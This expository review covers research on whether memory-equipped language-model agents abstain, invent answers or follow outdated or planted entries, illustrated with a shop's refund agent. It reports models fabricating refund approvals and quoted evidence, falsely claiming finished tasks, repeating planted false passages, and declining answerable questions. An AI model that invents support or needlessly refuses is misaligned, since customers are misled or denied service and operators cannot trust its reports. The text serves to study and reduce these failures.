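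Other work has found a much looser link between a model's internal signals and its answers. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one, which is much like putting a false entry in an agent's memory. A probe scored a corrupted problem higher than a clean one more than 98% of the time, but it predicted no better than chance whether the error would reach the final answer. The four models that ran without extended reasoning never expressed doubt in 258 problems each. When the researchers had a model redo the wrong step, the probe flagged about a third of the problems instead of nearly all of them, but accuracy didn't improve. Poor arithmetic may be part of the reason, since the models solved fewer than a third of even the clean problems.

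*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a similar gap in medicine. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B ranked hazardous cases above harmless ones 98.2% of the time, while the model's replies flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper reports the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures measure different things. A probe can rank cases almost perfectly while the model's replies miss hazards because its threshold for flagging them is too high.

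Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe of the model's internal activations ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 96% of the time. Ranking them by how far the model's output score for "yes" exceeded its score for "no" worked 89% of the time, but "yes" always scored higher, so the answer never changed. Subtracting a constant from the difference between the scores raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and so did putting four worked examples in the prompt. A version with 4 billion parameters had no such bias and got 93% right without either correction. The small model already had the bias before any training as an assistant, so rewards for sounding helpful cannot have created it.

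Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, applied the same kind of measurement to abstention, in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their questions included some with a passage that didn't contain the answer and some with a necessary document removed. For each question they computed a margin:

Δ = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins an abstention

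The sign of Δ predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time. Answerable questions had the higher margin in 81% of comparisons, so the scores reflected whether the evidence was there. But Δ still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

The researchers then traced which parts of each model contributed to the margin. Parts in earlier layers shifted it toward answering, and parts in later layers shifted it back, often by too little. Amplifying the later parts, even a thousandfold, hardly reduced the unsupported answers. A small classifier that read the activity of all these parts made the right decision 12 percentage points more often than the model's own margin did. Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control, not of knowledge. That probably describes many of the errors. But a signal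 that ranks 81% of pairs correctly is absent or wrong in many individual cases, and some of the 27% may be questions where the model had no internal signal of the gap.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

A model's internal state can also control its behaviour quite closely. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple choice with four options. In the first round, the models had to pick one. The study measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave its choice, adjusted for overconfidence. In the second round, the same questions had a fifth option, to abstain.

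GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and the less confident it had been in the first round, the more likely it was to abstain. The researchers fitted a curve to its choices:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty

The curve crosses one half at a confidence of about 77%, so GPT-4o behaved roughly as if it had a threshold there. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, its wording or how much Wikipedia had on the subject.

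To test for cause and effect, the researchers calculated the difference between Gemma 3 27B's average activations on 25 questions where it was confident and on 25 where it was not. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of these questions without any change. At the strongest settings, it abstained on 66.5% when pushed towards low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence.

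This is good evidence that something in those activations controls abstention, though it is less clear whether that something is confidence. The researchers selected the confident questions by how strongly the model favored its best answer over the fifth option, which was to abstain. The difference they added may therefore partly encode a preference for or against that option. The first round is cleaner evidence because it had no fifth option.

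Abstaining when confidence is low also helps only if answers given with higher confidence are more likely to be right. Gemma's confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one just 62% of the time. As the push towards high confidence raised the share of questions it answered from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on those answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the questions it had been declining were nearly as easy for it as the ones it had been answering. The threshold for abstaining differed between models too. The four in the main analysis abstained on between 27% and 82% of the questions, and Kumaran and colleagues left out a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4%.

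### When a name looks familiar

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a different trigger. The researchers traced how patterns of activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, each corresponding to a recognisable concept, strengthen or weaken one another, and found a "can't answer" circuit that is active by default. When the model is asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, a pattern for known entities activates and suppresses the circuit, which lets the model answer. When it is asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it declines. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" pattern, the model said that Batkin plays chess.

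The circuit can also misfire without interference. If the model recognises a name but has little other information about the person, this may be enough to suppress "can't answer", and the model then makes something up. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the method itself.

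Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar patterns that distinguish known from unknown entities. The patterns existed in a model before chat training and influenced refusals in the chat version, so chat training seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism.

Work on other models contradicts the idea that refusal is the default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model got 402 wrong and declined 147, all of them about events after its training data ended. On obscure older facts, it was wrong two-thirds of the time and never declined. In this model, answering looks like the default, and refusal needs a cue such as a recent year. Pushing the activations away from refusal turned most refusals into invented answers but left the correct answers intact,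 so it changed whether the model attempted an answer without changing the facts it could recall. The early build-up towards answering that Nguyen and colleagues found fits this account better than Anthropic's.

Both accounts may be right about their own models. Anthropic says that pretraining naturally leads models to guess and that Claude declines to because it was later trained not to hallucinate. A vendor that did less of that later training would end up with a model more like Kazei's, so an operator can't assume that a default found in one model holds in another.

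### A note that half matches

Suppose the shop's memory store has a third note: "28 October: The customer asked for a refund on the kettle." Retrieval would rank it highly because it shares a customer, product and subject with the question, but it doesn't contain the decision. None of these studies tested a note like this, and they suggest different things about it.

Huq and colleagues report the most reassuring results on detection. In all their insufficient cases, the documents shared words with the question but lacked the answer, and the probes for the three models in the table recognised 87% to 93% of these cases. However, the documents came from other questions, so few can have matched the question as closely as a note about the same customer's refund would.

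If Anthropic's account applies to facts in the context as well as names learned in training, the note could make the agent more likely to invent an approval than an empty store would. The customer, the kettle and the refund would all look familiar, and that familiarity might suppress "can't answer" even though the decision is missing.

According to Kumaran and colleagues, whether the model answers depends on how probable one particular answer seems. The note favours neither approval nor refusal, so it should change little. The danger would come from what the model has learned about shops in general. If the model gives "approved" a high probability because most shops approve most refunds, it will answer with or without the note.

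A model could detect a problem and still answer with confidence. In the case of the two cities, its activations may register that Leeds and York conflict, while the later date makes York seem very likely. The conflict need not lower the model's confidence in York, so if abstention depends on that confidence, the model could send the kettle there without asking the customer. That would also fit Goel and colleagues' observation that the sign of a wrong earlier step had no visible effect on the models' replies.

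An operator could test the familiarity explanation without access to activations by adding notes about the same customer that contain no information about the decision. If the agent invents more approvals as the notes accumulate, familiarity is probably part of the cause. If the rate stays the same, the model's general expectations about refunds are the more likely cause.

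## When the stored memory does not contain the answer

When an agent announces a refund that nobody recorded, its operator needs to know whether the model misread adequate notes or received notes that lacked the information needed to answer the customer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these cases with a definition that several later studies build on. A context is sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in it. The context has to contain everything needed for a definite answer, and the answer has to be of the right kind, such as a place when the question is where somebody was born.

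Software can apply this definition while an agent is working because doing so doesn't require knowing the true answer. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model of 2024, judge 115 difficult cases, and it matched the human labels on 93% of them.

Under this definition, a note that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient for a question about Bob's birthplace, because it does not connect her birthplace to his. If the notes support several answers, they must also contain something that decides between them, which is the difficulty with Leeds and York. The definition does not require the notes to be true, so a context that contains a wrong answer can still be sufficient.

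Suppose the shop's customer asks, "Have you approved my refund, and when will I get the money?" The search might return any one of these notes:

| Note in the context | What is the case | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| "The customer lives in York." | Nobody has recorded a decision | No |
| "The shop approved the kettle refund." | The payment date is in another system | No |
| "The shop approved the kettle refund and will pay on 10 November." | The decision concerns another customer, and the software filed it in the wrong place | Yes |

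If the notes contain only the customer's city, the agent should reply that it has no record of a decision. If they contain the approval but no date, it should report the approval and say it doesn't know when the money will arrive. The misfiled note is harder to handle because it gives the agent an answer, so an instruction to abstain when the notes lack one won't stop the agent from promising money on 10 November.

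Joren and colleagues found that the larger models of 2024 answered well when the context was sufficient, but often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when it was not. Leading models still got 35% to 62% of questions right without sufficient context, and an operator who blocked every such reply would lose those correct answers. That loss matters for general knowledge, but much less for refunds, where a correct answer without evidence is only a lucky guess.

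### A missing answer and a wrong one

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested whether small models handle a missing answer better than a wrong one. The test, GRAB-RAG, takes 1,000 questions from two public collections. Most of those in Natural Questions need a single fact, while those in HotpotQA need several facts combined. Each question comes with five passages, in up to four versions:

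- **Supportive:** all five places hold passages with the evidence for the answer, repeated where necessary.
- **Degraded:** three places hold such passages, and two hold passages that the search ranked highly but that lack the answer.
- **Missing:** all five passages lack the answer.
- **Misleading:** one passage gives a wrong answer, and the other four give none.

Software made each misleading passage by replacing the right answer with something similar. For example, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn became one about Anne Archer, with the rest of the text unchanged. This worked cleanly for 532 of the questions.

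Setiawan ran three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters (Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) under five policies. The basic policy was to answer only from the passages. Another added a rule to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information, and a longer version of that rule included an instruction to reason step by step about whether they did.

The remaining policies kept the abstention rule and added a check in which the model answered the question again without any passages. In one version, if the model was reasonably confident in this second answer, the software compared it with the first and abstained if they differed. In the other version, a separate model looked for passages that contradicted the second answer.

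| Policy | Answered despite a misleading passage | Answered with supportive passages | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Abstention rule | 41.6% | 79.3% | (baseline) |
| Rule with step-by-step reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Rule, then compare two answers | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Rule, then look for contradicting passages | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

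The last column covers only questions that a model answered correctly from supportive passages under the abstention rule, and shows how many of them it declined under each policy. It therefore excludes correct answers lost to the abstention rule itself. The rule made the models decline 378 questions with supportive passages that they had answered without it, and 45.8% of those answers had been right.

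With the abstention rule, the models answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing, and at most 1% of those that also had a misleading version. One misleading passage raised the share answered to 41.6% on average, ranging from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. Of these answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were right.

Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading question as a failure, which is harsh. The prompt told the models to use only the passages, and a model that repeated the planted name was following that instruction. The models also had little other information to use, since they got only 12% of these questions right from their weights alone. Most of the errors are therefore faithful mistakes, like sending the kettle to York because of a wrong note.

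The remaining third of the answers are more worrying because they were neither the planted name nor the right one. Some may be variants of the planted name that the software failed to match. But if many were invented, a single passage that seems to answer the question can make a model more likely to invent answers of its own, as well as supplying it with a false fact.

The models abstained more often on misleading HotpotQA questions (82%, averaged over all policies) than on those from Natural Questions (52%). Setiawan suggests that a changed name breaks the chain of facts that a HotpotQA question relies on, and that the models respond to the inconsistency by abstaining. If so, a false entry is most dangerous when the context contains nothing else related to it.

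Comparing two answers cut the response to misleading passages to 13.3%, but the models then declined half of the questions they had been getting right. This check would help the shop even less, because it works only if the model has its own knowledge of the subject. On HotpotQA, Phi declined 95% of the questions when it had no passages, so the check rarely had anything to compare. It would rarely have anything to compare for a customer's refund either. If the model did guess "approved", the guess would agree with a false approval in the notes, and the check would let the reply through. Setiawan found the same problem in the search for contradicting passages, which failed when the model's memory and the misleading passage shared an error.

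### Searching once and searching again

Research on models' internals leaves it unclear whether notes that partly match a question make an agent more or less careful. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) provides behavioural evidence using the computer game Minecraft.

The researchers took the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025 and generated 700 questions whose answers it contained. They added 300 questions about things the wiki covered only later, such as how many points of protection copper horse armour gives. The old pages describe leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour but not copper. The researchers put the questions to 27 models, running each with and without extended reasoning where they could, which made 40 configurations.

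| | Unanswerable questions: admitted not knowing | Answerable questions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search, five passages | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

Models abstained much more often after a single search, and the increase was significant in 38 of the 40 configurations. Llama 3.3 70B invented a figure of 8 points without a search and abstained with one. Gemma 4 31B, given the old pages, replied that they listed only the other four materials. Related text can evidently help a model detect that the answer is missing.

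Models abstained less, however, when they received ten related passages instead of five. All ten models tested also abstained less when a question opened with a short scene about familiar parts of the game, which drew the search towards familiar pages. The shop's agent may therefore do better with a few relevant notes than with everything stored about the customer.

The further searches most closely resemble how an agent with a memory tool works. The model judged whether its passages were sufficient and, if not, requested more. Abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations, while accuracy hardly changed. GPT-OSS 120B once correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched again, found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. Thakur and colleagues could not separate the effect of the extra passages from that of asking the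 model to assess them, so it isn't clear which one an operator should change.

Thakur and colleagues also identified premise denial, in which the model rejects something in the question that it has no means of checking. This is easy to mistake for abstention. For example, Qwen3 32B declared that copper horse armour "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give 0 points. The shop's agent would do the same if it replied, "We have not approved your refund." The notes show no approval, but the finance team may have approved the refund that morning. The notes would support the reply "I have no record of a decision" instead.

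Without a search, extended reasoning made 8 of the 13 models that allowed the comparison significantly less likely to admit ignorance, and they mostly denied the premise instead. With a search, the effect varied by model. The prompt didn't mention that the game might have changed since the pages were written. Adding this might have prevented some of the denials, but Thakur and colleagues did not test it.

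### Questions that the notes answer in part

Customers often ask several questions at once, and a model has to answer some and decline others in the same reply. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* reports a November 2026 pilot study of this problem. In one scenario, a student asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score the course requires and whether an average of 70% is enough. The assistant's reference material covers one, two or all three parts. The study used five such scenarios, with 30 cases in total, and each model answered every case five times.

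Many of the incomplete packages made an unsupported answer seem plausible. One stated that visa holders pay a health surcharge and that their families have the same entitlement to care, but it didn't state what the surcharge covers. The package therefore didn't establish that healthcare is free for the whole family, though a reader could easily assume so.

Without further instruction, Llama 3.1 8B made unsupported claims about 90% of the parts that the material didn't cover. Adding a sentence that told it to answer only from the material and to say where the material fell short cut this to 6%. The same sentence had eliminated unsupported claims from claude-haiku-4-5. Llama also began declining to answer 7% of the parts that the material did cover, while claude-haiku-4-5 declined none.

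The remaining errors were subtler. The models overstated the material, so "most programmes require 6.5" became a flat requirement of 6.5, and "many job sites prohibit bots" became "no". A shop's agent would make this error if its notes read "refunds usually arrive within five days" and it told the customer, "Your money will arrive within five days." The reply looks well supported, and a customer who hasn't seen the notes can't detect the change.

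It is hard to tell how common this is. When claude-haiku-4-5 graded its own replies, it found an added or strengthened claim in 2% of the covered parts. The stronger claude-sonnet-5-5 graded the same replies and found one in 17%. The author labelled 30 parts by hand and agreed with the stronger grader on 22. The finding that one sentence stops most gap-filling is much firmer, because both graders' results support it.

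Automatic scoring can also hide the improvement. RAGAS faithfulness, a standard measure, is the share of statements in a reply that the context supports. It gave less than full marks to all 20 replies in a hand-labelled sample, including five that the author considered faultless, partly because it counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. An operator who chose prompts by this score would penalise honest abstention, much as accuracy tests do.

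### When compressed memory removes the gap from view

How a system stores its memory can also affect whether it abstains from answering. A model keeps some of the numbers it computes for each token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again for every new token. The cache for a long document takes up a lot of computer memory.

A method called Cartridges replaces the numbers a model stores when it reads a document with a much smaller set, perhaps 2% of the original size. To produce the smaller set, the model generates conversations about parts of the document, and a training procedure adjusts the set until the model responds almost as it would with the full text in its context. The training doesn't change the model's weights.

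In *Cartridges++*, Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) loaded compressed patient records or research papers into small models and asked 50 questions from each field about other documents, so the memory could not support an answer. The prompt didn't mention abstaining. The models abstained on at most 10% of the questions with a Cartridge, compared with 36% to 98% when they had the full documents, no documents, or a cache shortened by simple deletion. Models with a shortened cache that were about equally accurate on these questions abstained far more often than those with a Cartridge, so better guessing doesn't explain the difference.

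The likely cause is the training, which rewards only good answers to questions about the document. The models also invented support for their answers. One model with a patient's record in its Cartridge was asked when the Dalai Lama was born. It quoted the record as giving 1955, but the record contains no such line, and the correct year is 1935.

Laguna and colleagues reduced this kind of contamination either by mixing a small share of ordinary conversations into the training or by having software load the Cartridge only for questions that resembled those about its document. The second method would probably not help the shop, because a question about a missing refund decision closely resembles questions the notes can answer. AWS and Mem0 store memories as text, so their customers don't face the problem in that form. But if an operator adopted learned compression to save money, its agent could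 abstain less often without the operator seeing any fall in accuracy on questions the memory covers.

### Declining when the answer is there

An agent that never invents a refund could still be useless if it also declines to report decisions that are in its notes. This error, called false abstention, is common enough to change which model looks best.

*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on business questions about fictional companies, in Japanese and English. The models were prompted to answer from the documents and to say when they could not. In each language, 54 questions had an answer in the documents and 60 had no reliable one.

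| | Abstained correctly (Japanese / English) | Declined answerable questions (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% / 96.7% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 90.0% / 93.3% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 88.3% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% / 83.3% | 21.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 gave five fewer unsupported answers than GPT-5 out of 120 questions, but it also declined 21 more of the 108 answerable questions. If an operator expected equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the extra caution would be worthwhile only if an invented answer did nearly five times as much harm as a needless refusal. A false promise of money may well do a shop that much harm, but a wrong guess about a product's colour probably doesn't. These models are from 2025, so their rates are weak evidence about current models from the same vendors.

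Llama did badly on both measures, so more refusals don't always mean better judgement. Itai and colleagues suggest that weaker models decline to answer when they cannot work out the answer from documents that contain it. Nearly all the models failed when the software had split a large table into pieces and shuffled them, and they often abstained although every piece was present. An agent may overlook a refund decision in the same way if its memory store has split one record into several entries.

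Vendors can train a model to abstain more, but it then seems to decline more answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones. Thakur and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-3B with Trust-Align 3B, a version trained for abstention. With one search, correct abstentions rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained version attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Two similar models showed the same tradeoff.

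An agent can also deny having any memory. Suppose the York note is in the context, but the model replies that it has no memory of earlier conversations. That is true of the model, but the agent does have stored memory, and the customer has to give the address again. In August 2026 an agent gave this reply while its context contained the fact its developer had just repeated. A search of 88 logged calls found no other such reply.

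The cause isn't clear. The model may have overlooked notes at the end of a long context, in which case moving them should help. Or it may have repeated a stock phrase that was accurate for chatbots without a memory, in which case it would be better to explain in the instructions that the notes are the agent's record of earlier conversations.

### Missing files and tools in leading models

A system card is a vendor's report on the tests it ran before releasing a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on input hallucinations, in which a model invents the contents of a missing file or acts as if it had a tool that it lacks. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card's results from April 2026, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set contained tasks that needed an unavailable tool, such as a database query, and the other contained prompts with a missing attachment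 or a blank placeholder.

Mythos Preview avoided hallucination on 84.8% of prompts with missing tools and 93.8% of prompts with missing content. The best earlier scores were 61.8% and 80.8%. According to the news story *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), Opus 4.7 scored 89.5% on prompts with missing tools.

This is rapid progress, but the missing-content test is probably easier than the shop's case. When a prompt mentions an attachment that isn't there, the gap is easy to notice. The shop's notes contain no such clue, and the other notes about the customer make the context look complete. Even on the missing-content test, Mythos Preview invented something in about 31 of the 500 prompts.

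Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports further improvement, with the model less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. But a different kind of invention increased. On factual questions without documents, the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

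### How far small models are a guide

Much of the detailed evidence comes from models that few companies would choose for a customer service agent. Even for one small model, results vary widely between tests. When told to abstain if evidence was missing, Llama 3.1 8B answered anyway less than 1% of the time in Setiawan's test, 6% in the pilot on partly covered questions, and 17% in English and 40% in Japanese in the test by Itai and colleagues. Setiawan required the model to mark every reply "answer" or "abstain", which may have made abstaining easier. The questions and documents also differed. None of these figures can serve as an estimate for a particular shop.

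The comparisons within each study are more likely to carry over. Thakur and colleagues found that larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with how often a model admitted ignorance. The size comparison covered 20 open-weight models, and the date comparison covered all 27. The newest closed models may still be better at admitting ignorance, as Anthropic's results on missing inputs suggest. But the findings from Thakur and colleagues suggest that such gains depend on training models specifically to do this and don't come automatically with greater ability.

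There is less reason to expect a stronger model to help when a stored entry is wrong. Setiawan cites earlier work in which leading models readily followed coherent false evidence, even when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. A well-written false approval of a refund doesn't conflict with anything the model learned in training. A stronger model might notice odd wording or an odd date, but otherwise it needs the payment ledger or another entry that contradicts the approval to detect the error.

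## When stored entries contradict each other

The shop's March note lists the customer's city as Leeds, and its June note lists York. The customer may have moved, one note may be a mistake, or one city may be a term-time address. A note can also contradict the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. For example, a note may list store credit as the shop's only form of refund, while the model has learned from thousands of other shops that refunds go back to the customer's card.

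| Contradiction | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new version of one fact | The customer moved from Leeds to York | The newer entry |
| Two sources that disagree | One note has the refund approved and another has it refused | The evidence behind each note |
| Entry against parametric knowledge | Store credit, where most shops refund the card | The entry, if it is genuine |
| Apparent contradiction | York in term time, Leeds in the holidays | The dates or conditions under which each entry holds |

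*MemConflict* tests three of these. It uses "dynamic" for a true update, "static" for a later false statement about something that can't change, such as a birthplace, and "conditional" for values that hold in different circumstances, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. A memory system can handle one of these well and another badly. *EMIR²* (2026) reports results for six systems. One of them, Mem0, answered 77% of the conditional questions correctly but only 12% of the dynamic and 19% of the static ones. None of the six reached 50% on either of the last two types.

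### Why a search returns both versions

"The customer lives in Leeds" and "The customer lives in York" differ only in the city name, so their embeddings are close together, and both are close to any question about where the customer lives. Whether a sentence is still true has almost no effect on its embedding. *TEMPS* (2026) describes the result as retrieval that matches on meaning, misses relationships in time and returns outdated documents.

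In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested a memory system called LightMem on conversations in which a later statement made an earlier one untrue without mentioning it. For example, a user who cycled to work later reported a broken leg. When the researchers asked directly whether the old fact still held, LightMem retrieved both the old and the new statement 71% of the time. It ranked the old one first in 88% of cases and the new one first in 5%.

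The wording of the questions probably explains much of this gap. A question about whether the user still cycles to work shares its subject with the old statement, but not with the new one about a broken leg. When the researchers made a request that mentioned neither fact, such as for a commuting plan, the old evidence came first 26% of the time and the new evidence 20%. This should be less of a problem for the shop's notes, because both are about the customer's city, but a message that mentioned Leeds could still push the March note to the top.

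Operators can give recent entries a higher score, as *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) proposes. This helps with addresses but can give too low a score to a nut allergy the customer mentioned three years ago. *Re3* (2025) criticises fixed formulas for this reason and trains a component to balance relevance and recency for each question. Either method may rank the York note above the Leeds one, but if the software fetches ten entries, both will probably still reach the model.

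### An old version beside the new one

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an old entry is harmless when the new one is also present. They used a published set of numbered statements in which later ones replace earlier ones. Many replacements contradict common knowledge. For instance, an early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd.

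The researchers took 74 questions whose answer had changed and gave the model four statements for each. In one condition, one statement gave the latest answer and the other three were unrelated. In the other condition, a statement giving the obsolete answer replaced one of the unrelated ones. The researchers instructed the model to use only these statements and to treat higher-numbered statements as newer replacements.

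Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered all 74 questions without the obsolete version, but only 33 (44.6%) with it. Qwen3-14B fell from 74 to 65 (87.8%). In all 50 cases where a model went from right to wrong, it gave the obsolete answer.

The researchers also ran a keyword search over the full set of 455 statements and put 100 questions to Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as they increased the retrieved text from about four statements to about 34, even though the search found the latest version every time.

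Encouraging the model to answer "unknown" didn't solve the problem either. Under an earlier prompt that did so, Qwen2.5-7B answered "unknown" to 38 of the 74 questions when the obsolete version was present and to 34 when it was absent. It was abstaining for some reason other than the contradiction, and it still gave the obsolete answer 27 times.

The obsolete answers in this study were mostly true in the real world, so the models may have preferred them because of their training. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this from the effect of the old statement itself.

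Two other experiments suggest that the old text itself influences the model. *Lost with a Map* (2026) describes a test with pairs of conversations, in which the same statement was current in one and superseded in the other. The researchers hid the statement and measured how much the model's output changed. Hiding a superseded statement had about a third of the effect of hiding a current one in Qwen-7B, and more than half the effect in OLMo-7B. Hiding a statement doesn't change the model's weights, so the influence must have come from the text.

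Zhao, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *TASK Memory*, stored 100 facts, revised 50 of them and kept both versions. Qwen3-8B gave the old value in 53% of its answers about revised facts, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 14%. The original entries were invented and contradicted common knowledge, so the models are unlikely to have learned them in training. The two rates differ so much that neither is a safe estimate for another model.

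### A note against the weights

Research on conflicts between a model's context and its weights predates agents with memory stores. As Zhao and colleagues recount, Longpre and colleagues showed in 2021 that models can rely too heavily on what they learned in training and ignore the passage they are given. In 2024 Xie and colleagues showed that models can also readily accept a passage that is coherent but wrong, and a survey by Xu and colleagues covered both behaviours. Many of the proposed remedies push a model towards its context regardless of the question.

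Zhao and colleagues found both behaviours in the same models. They gave five open models, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, a note containing a new fact. The note stayed in the context even when the question was about something else. Two kinds of error appeared, in addition to the confusion between versions described above:

- **Ignoring the note.** On questions where the model's weights held the old fact, it gave that fact despite the note in 5% to 46% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.
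- **Misapplying the note.** On similar questions about other people or things, which the model could answer correctly without the note, it gave the note's answer in 5% to 24% of cases.

If a shop's agent promised a refund to the customer's card when its notes allowed only store credit, it would be ignoring a note. If the notes mentioned that the customer's mother lives in Bath and the agent sent the customer's kettle there, it would be misapplying one. The agent can't ignore a note about the customer's own city or refund status in favor of something the model learned in training, because the model's weights contain neither fact.

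Pushing the model towards its context doesn't cure both errors. When Zhao and colleagues added a general push of this kind to Qwen3-8B, the model used the note on 88% of reworded questions about its subject, exactly as before. But the share of questions about other subjects that it answered from the note rose from 39% to 44%. (These figures are higher than those in the list because they include questions the model couldn't answer without the note.)

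### How TASK memory decides whether to use a note

Zhao and colleagues built a system that makes this decision separately for each note and question. For every fact, it stores a text note, a weight edit and two steering vectors. The note holds the fact, its source, its version number and a link to any entry it replaces. The weight edit is a small change to one layer of the model that the software can load and remove. The steering vectors are lists of numbers added to the model's activations to push it towards using or disregarding the note.

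To make the edit, the software runs the model on several sentences about the subject and averages the activations at the subject's name. This average is the key, k. It then finds an adjustment to the layer's output, δ, that makes the new fact a likely continuation. The change to the layer's weights is:

ΔW = δuᵀ / (kᵀu), so that ΔW × k = δ

Here u is a version of the key k that gives less weight to patterns common in ordinary text. When the model processes the subject's name, its activations resemble k, so the edit adds roughly δ, but it adds almost nothing to activations unlike k.

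The same key shows whether a question is about the subject. The software computes a match score from the activations for each token in the question and keeps the highest:

match = highest value of (u · activations) / (u · k)

The key itself has a score of 1. When the software saves a fact, it sets a threshold halfway between the lowest score among texts about the subject and the highest score among similar texts about other subjects. If a question scores above the threshold, the software gives the model the note, the edit and the vector that favours the note. If the question scores below it, the software adds only the other vector.

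Training adjusts the two vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It adjusts one until the model gives the note's answer to questions about the subject. It adjusts the other until the model answers unrelated questions as it would without the note, even when the note is in its context.

With both the note and the vectors, the five models ignored the note in at most 1.5% of cases. On questions where misapplication had been common, it fell to between 1% and 7%. The vectors contain no facts. Without the text note, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer only 1.7% of the time, the same as the unmodified model. The weight edit didn't help with single facts, but it raised accuracy from 69% to 77% on questions that combine several.

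Few teams could use the full system, because it requires access to the model's weights, which rules out closed models, and saving one fact took about 29 seconds on a graphics processor. In tests on long conversations, where facts are less neatly phrased, Qwen3-8B answered 34% of questions correctly with TASK memory and 60% with the whole conversation in its context. Zhao and colleagues also warn that making a model use its notes more reliably makes it more likely to use wrong notes.

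However, one part of the system, removing old versions from the search, works with any model. In a development test with Qwen3-8B and ordinary keyword search, it raised the share of answers giving the current value from 69% to 94% and cut the share giving the old value from 51% to under 1%.

### Retiring the old version

Retiring an entry means removing it from ordinary retrieval but keeping it on file. Mem0's developers stopped deleting old entries because they were losing information, and AWS's default prompt leaves old entries unchanged. Retiring an old entry preserves its information without leaving the model to choose between two versions. *LatticeMind* (2026) describes a shared memory for several agents, which marks one value as current and labels the other contested or superseded.

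Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested what happens when nothing retires old entries. A simulated agent learned from experience which software tool worked for each kind of task, and then the researchers changed which tools worked without telling it. In the period after the change, these were the success rates:

| Memory | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Keeps every entry | 21% |
| Overwrites an entry after a new success | 21% |
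| None | 31% |
| Retires contradicted entries (TEPA) | 95% |

Overwriting failed because the agent saved only successes. It kept following the old entry to a tool that no longer worked, so it had no new success to save.

Simple programs made the choices in this test, so the 21% doesn't show how often a language model would follow an outdated note. The more general result is a condition under which memory does more harm than good:

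chance of retrieving the old entry × chance of following it > benefit of the entries that are still true

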